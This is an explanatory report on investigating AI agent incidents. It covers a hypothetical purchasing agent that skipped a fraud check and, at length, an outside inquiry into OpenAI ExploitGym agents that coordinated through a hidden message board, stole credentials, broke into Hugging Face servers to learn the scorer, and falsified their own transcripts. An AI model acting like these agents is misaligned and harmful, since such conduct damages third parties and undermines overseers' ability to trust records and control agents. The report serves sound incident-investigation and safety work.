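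Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for these tests. After cheating at the guessing game, Kimi K2 Thinking called its own solution legitimate in 16 of 20 interviews. When the researchers gave it the same kind of transcript to read as an outsider, it never called the solution legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models to predict their own behaviour. Neither did better than the other model trained on the same data, and the researchers found no sign that a model has private knowledge of what causes its behaviour.

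*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, sensibly proposes that investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations, test those explanations by changing the agent's circumstances, and rely on a conclusion only when independent experiments agree.

### Readings from inside the model

An investigator with access to a model's internals can also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate activations into words or labelled concepts. They had an AI predictor read a transcript, with or without a tool's output, and judge whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor was no more accurate with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.

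The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. One tool's descriptions stated a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. Similar tools have been better at finding odd behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, which tend to stand out because they introduce concepts that are not in the prompt.

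A reading taken just before the purchasing agent paid might show that the model was representing the changed account and the deadline, but this would be useful only if the chain of thought were missing, since the text already contains both. Internal readings could add more if an investigator suspected that the agent thought the job was a test but didn't write that down. However, nobody has a reliable way to check whether readings of that kind are correct. The study covered only two open models, so its results may not hold for larger models or better tools.

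### Does acting on a ground amount to intent?

If the tests confirm that the deadline led the agent to skip the call, then under the definition from the previous section, the agent intended to finish by noon and to skip the call, but not to pay a fraudster. Some researchers think even this description of the agent's intentions needs more care.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AISI, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and enthusiasts took such moments as proof of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

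Summerfield and colleagues discuss the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs, compare it with a control condition, and avoid words such as "pretending" without evidence. Before calling a false statement deception, for example, they would want evidence that the model also represented the facts accurately. They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about the actor's own desires.

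They first report, correctly, that models mentioned the hints they used in only about 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Later they mistakenly give the same range as the share of cases in which models failed to mention the hints, which makes the problem look much smaller.

Defenders of the research reply that a single example can prove that a failure is possible, which is often the only purpose of a safety test. They also argue that comparing a model to an actor supports talk of motives, because if a model reliably plays a character with certain aims, describing those aims helps people predict what it will do. The company in the purchasing case put such a character in charge of its payments, so it needs to know how that character treats deadlines.

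An incident investigator has to start from the single case that caused the harm, but any explanation of it still needs counts and controls. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges that even alarming behaviour often has a possible benign explanation. An investigator can reasonably write that the agent "put the deadline before the check" if the report describes the reruns that support this claim. Writing that "the agent decided to defraud the supplier" would go far beyond the evidence.

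### What a transcript shows about people

Criminal law currently judges people and companies, not software, so a prosecutor's questions about intent are about them. A transcript can be much stronger evidence on those questions because it contains people's writing as well as the agent's.

If a manager had typed "Skip the call, I need this paid by noon", the message would show what he asked for, even if the agent's written reasoning was unfaithful. It would not show that he wanted a fraudster to have the money, but if he also knew why the rule existed, it would be strong evidence that he had accepted the risk of fraud. The investigator would still have to confirm that he had typed the message himself.

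The agent's description of the manager is weaker evidence. A line such as "The user wants me to ignore the policy" shows how the agent interpreted the request, but the manager may have said only "by noon".

Records from earlier runs can show what a company knew. In the invented archive, the agent had already skipped the call six times. If an access log shows that a manager opened those transcripts in January and left the agent's permissions unchanged, he will struggle to claim in March that the failure surprised him. If nobody opened them, the company had the information but perhaps no one there knew it, which looks more like negligence.

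The Justice Department's memorandum likewise directs prosecutors to examine people's instructions, warnings and decisions. In most cases, an investigator can establish these without determining what, if anything, the agent intended.

### Which explanation of the payment survives?

If the sample record is complete, its inputs already rule out a user's order and a prompt injection as causes. The agent's written reasoning also makes a simple misreading of the policy unlikely. An investigator could test for a misreading by adding a sentence to the policy that says the rule covers suppliers already on file. If the agent still skipped the call as often as before, confusion about the rule's scope was probably not the cause.

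The best remaining explanation is a knowing skip, meaning only that the agent had the rule right and paid without making the call. If removing the deadline also ended the skips, the investigator could add that the agent put speed first.

Nobody had told the agent whether the call-back rule or the deadline took priority. It may have treated the deadline as the more important order, much as Gemini did with its maths problems in DeepMind's study. Adding a line that gives the call-back rule priority might end the skips whether the agent had misjudged its instructions or disregarded a rule it recognised as binding, so the reruns can't show which it did. The manufacturer should still add the line and have the payment tool enforce the rule.

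## What did investigators learn from the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack?

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they left more than a thousand transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, compared with a dozen lines for the purchasing agent's record. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they could learn from the transcripts in six days at OpenAI's offices.

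### How the attack happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

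Many of the tasks were impossible because the weakness they named gave no route to the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent were impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They could all reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages, and on 8 July some found that they could leave each other messages there in folder names. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate any flag without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed (in the sense that they repeatedly wrote it and acted on it) that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag that way. As far as Wijk and colleagues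 know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their calculated flags.

The agents spent the next few days trying to get past it anyway. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose private files and then run the agents' own commands. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 production workers (the programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July many agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

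### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organisations are nonprofits that study AI safety. On 29 July the three agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from 7 July or later.

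The investigators were due to visit once, for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. The Indian Express reports that they could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until 10 each night. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

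The investigators could not run the research model that had driven the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for each dataset.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. The investigators' first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

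OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, which tends to find what the company already knows about. On the second visit, the investigators checked for gaps by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

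For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. These 1,196 transcripts brought the total to about 1,300, excluding overlaps. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93, the agent but not the action behind six, and nothing for the last one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. The first figure is slightly generous, since a sample of 100 with one miss is also consistent with a true share of about 95 per cent. Some transcripts broke off early, and others lost recent entries when the agent's software restarted.

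The additional transcripts changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of an agent's name. They also learned then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed both facts if they had stopped after the two days first planned.

The investigators could measure the gap only because the board was a second record, kept separately from the transcripts. In the purchasing case, the bank's ledger would serve as that second record. A regulator who receives a company's selection of transcripts should ask how they were selected and request an outside list to check the selection against.

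### Counting the agents and dating their actions

The two best-known figures from the report are the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and the roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face. The first figure is fairly reliable because it closely matches the 1,196 transcripts that the simple text search found. The second comes from an AI model that read every transcript and flagged those in which the agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack. An agent that only searched the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials could therefore count as an attacker.

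The number of messages depends on what counts as one. Agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and these pieces make up most of the 1.2 million entries. Once the investigators had put the files back together, their tables gave about 70,300 messages and 5,200 files for 7 to 13 July. (The figure of about 63,000 messages elsewhere in the report matches these tables only without automated logs and messages about coordination.)

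Working out when the agents took each action was harder. The transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but not for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for steps where an agent had seen the current time, for example in a website's response, and estimated the times of the steps in between by spacing them evenly. If an agent saw 09:00 at step 100 and 09:10 at step 200, they dated step 150 to 09:05.

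To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours out. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster. But OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes.

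The reconstructed times are accurate enough to put the main steps of the attack in order, but they don't settle every question about which agent acted first. For example, three agents seem to have falsified their transcripts before the agent whose method the others copied did, but the investigators could not rule out an error in the reconstructed times.

### What were the agents after?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". This differs from early accounts such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, which was written before either report appeared and said the goal was to steal test solutions.

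The agents' situation supports this. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so there was no genuine solution to steal, and they could calculate the flags themselves. They lacked a way past the transcript check they expected. The investigators believe that plans to defeat that check made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began.

The other evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals, and labelled every reason it found.

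| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records of attempts for about 30.

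This is strong evidence that almost all of these agents wanted to know about the scorer, and much weaker evidence that this was their main aim. The investigators had no time to check the model's labels carefully, and they call the two leading motives "often ambiguous". An agent might want a record of someone else's attempt to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. If the model had mislabelled 15 of the 60, the two motives would be equally common. The sample also consists of agents that joined after others had made the attack possible. The agent that prompted the search for credentials wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, which fits either motive. Some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

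OpenAI still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions. If they were instead trying to learn how the scorer works, they were still cheating, but better protection for answer keys would do little to stop them. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents credit for reporting them, might help more.

If the main model had not been locked away, investigators could have tested the finding with a counterfactual rerun, telling the agents exactly how the scorer worked and checking whether they still attacked Hugging Face. Instead, they could only play back the recorded transcripts, so their conclusion depends on written reasoning that may not reflect why the agents acted as they did.

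### What the agents knew, and who was directing them

In a smaller check of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something unintended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

A few agents held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hacked account because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed the email dropped the idea. None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

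It is less clear whose instructions the agents were following. OpenAI told each agent to use only the named weakness, but agents also received assignments from other agents on the board and may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, though whether that explains the behaviour was outside the investigators' scope. One coordinating agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with that coordinator, often through intermediaries. The runs had no parent links between them, so the investigators had to trace these chains of delegation message by message.

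Ezell and colleagues' three groups of causes fit the case well. Training that rewarded persistence and collaboration is a system factor, the impossible tasks and the shared package service are contextual factors, and the false belief about the scorer is a cognitive error. Of these causes, investigators needed the transcripts only to find the false belief, which no server log would have recorded.

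### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, agents had falsified entries so that the record showed a different command or result from the real one. The investigators saw only small tests, which were easy to spot, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The true share is probably higher, because the AI model that searched for falsified entries missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew about. The investigators also could not rule out subtler changes.

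In the Hugging Face attack, the agent altered the transcript during the run, although the company usually has the most reason to do so. A hash chain would not have exposed the change.

Investigators normally trust tool results more than the chain of thought, but in these runs the tool results were sometimes false, and the reasoning beside them openly described the falsification. A search for attempts by the agents to disguise their reasoning found none. Future models may start to disguise theirs if they learn that investigators read it.

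Investigators can still use the other 93 per cent. Agents had to prepare each falsification with steps that appear in the transcript, so a reader can look for them. But if an agent could alter its own record, a tool result should count as established only when a log the agent could not alter confirms it.

OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if those transcripts came from a different log. OpenAI could settle this by comparing the two versions of the 96 runs.

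### AI models as readers

At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 250 hours to read one transcript of five million tokens. The investigators had 1,300 transcripts and six days, so AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The agents searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with transcripts, and gave the investigators the passages they rated most important. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but had little time to use the results of several searches.

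The AI readers made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept an agent's own view of what it was doing. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous". In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the concern might be overstated because the agent had approval from the message board, meaning the other attackers.

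GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one. A model from another company would have been a useful second reader, but OpenAI would have had to send its transcripts to a competitor's systems. Investigators can also plant known examples in the transcripts and count how many each reader misses.

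These errors affect some findings more than others. A text search found the 1,196 transcripts, and anyone with the data could repeat it. The motive labels are less reliable because they depend on a model's judgement of ambiguous passages. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker still, because a credulous reader is most likely to fail at detecting deception.

### Checking the account against other records

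Hugging Face's records are the most independent source, since neither OpenAI nor its agents wrote them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Investigators can use server logs like these to establish what the intruders did and when, but could not have learned from them about the message board or the mistaken belief about the scorer.

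Matching identifiers linked the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting their theft. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
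|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Transcripts and message board | Its own logs, transcripts and training runs | Its own servers |
| Period covered | Mostly 7–13 July | April to 20 July | Two and a half days in July |
| Measure of scale | About 700 attacking agents | Code run on 41 production workers | About 17,600 actions |
| Best suited to show | What the agents wrote about their aims | How the attack worked, and what came before and after | What reached the victim |

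The investigators' and OpenAI's accounts agree closely on timing. The investigators put the first disclosure of a Hugging Face server's files at around 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. The investigators put the first command run on a Hugging Face worker at around 16:00 that day, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. This agreement is reassuring, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because the investigators took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. The end of the attack is better corroborated. Hugging Face reports cutting off access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents' credentials failing.

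### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of its terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so many others appear only as paraphrases. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

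Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, made the strongest criticism of the inquiry's scope. He told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered "only a small part" of what happened. Agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July, after the agreed period, and he considers that incident probably more important for judging how serious the matter was and whether OpenAI has fixed it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that AI companies could give outsiders access to their systems, since outsiders get access to nuclear and aviation systems despite trade secrets.

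The scope also left out what OpenAI's staff knew, which matters greatly to California's claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity in late May, so the Indian Express's statement that the agents hacked systems for two months "without anyone realizing" is too strong. On 27 June, after an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of this at the time. No outsider has published a check of OpenAI's account.

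The investigators address part of the criticism in a footnote. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for sharing additional data at their request, although it did not immediately agree to every request. When they proposed a broader set of data on 3 August, they offered to go ahead without it, and OpenAI accepted because collecting the data would have taken substantial extra time. OpenAI's spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent.

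The investigators' conclusions look independent, since they contradict OpenAI on the agents' motive and on the falsified transcripts. But the inquiry's scope was not independent, because the company under investigation decided which weeks, records and quotations the public would see. In an air accident, by contrast, the NTSB takes custody of the recorders.

### What METR wants next time

METR published a proposal for such inquiries before its staff began this one. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

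A full investigation would first establish what the agents did and why, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the root cause, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones to establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was closer to the shorter kind.

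| What METR asks for | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to recreate the incident | A bit over 90 per cent of the board's activity for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None; training was out of scope |
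| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

OpenAI investigated the root cause itself and reports that agents' probing of off-limits infrastructure increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent received a positive score after copying the hidden program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and system prompt used in OpenAI's products. These findings are plausible, but some come from preliminary experiments, and outside researchers would need the access METR listed to check them.

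An outside team could still rerun the agents with an accurate description of the scorer if OpenAI agreed or a court ordered it. OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and did not report deleting them.
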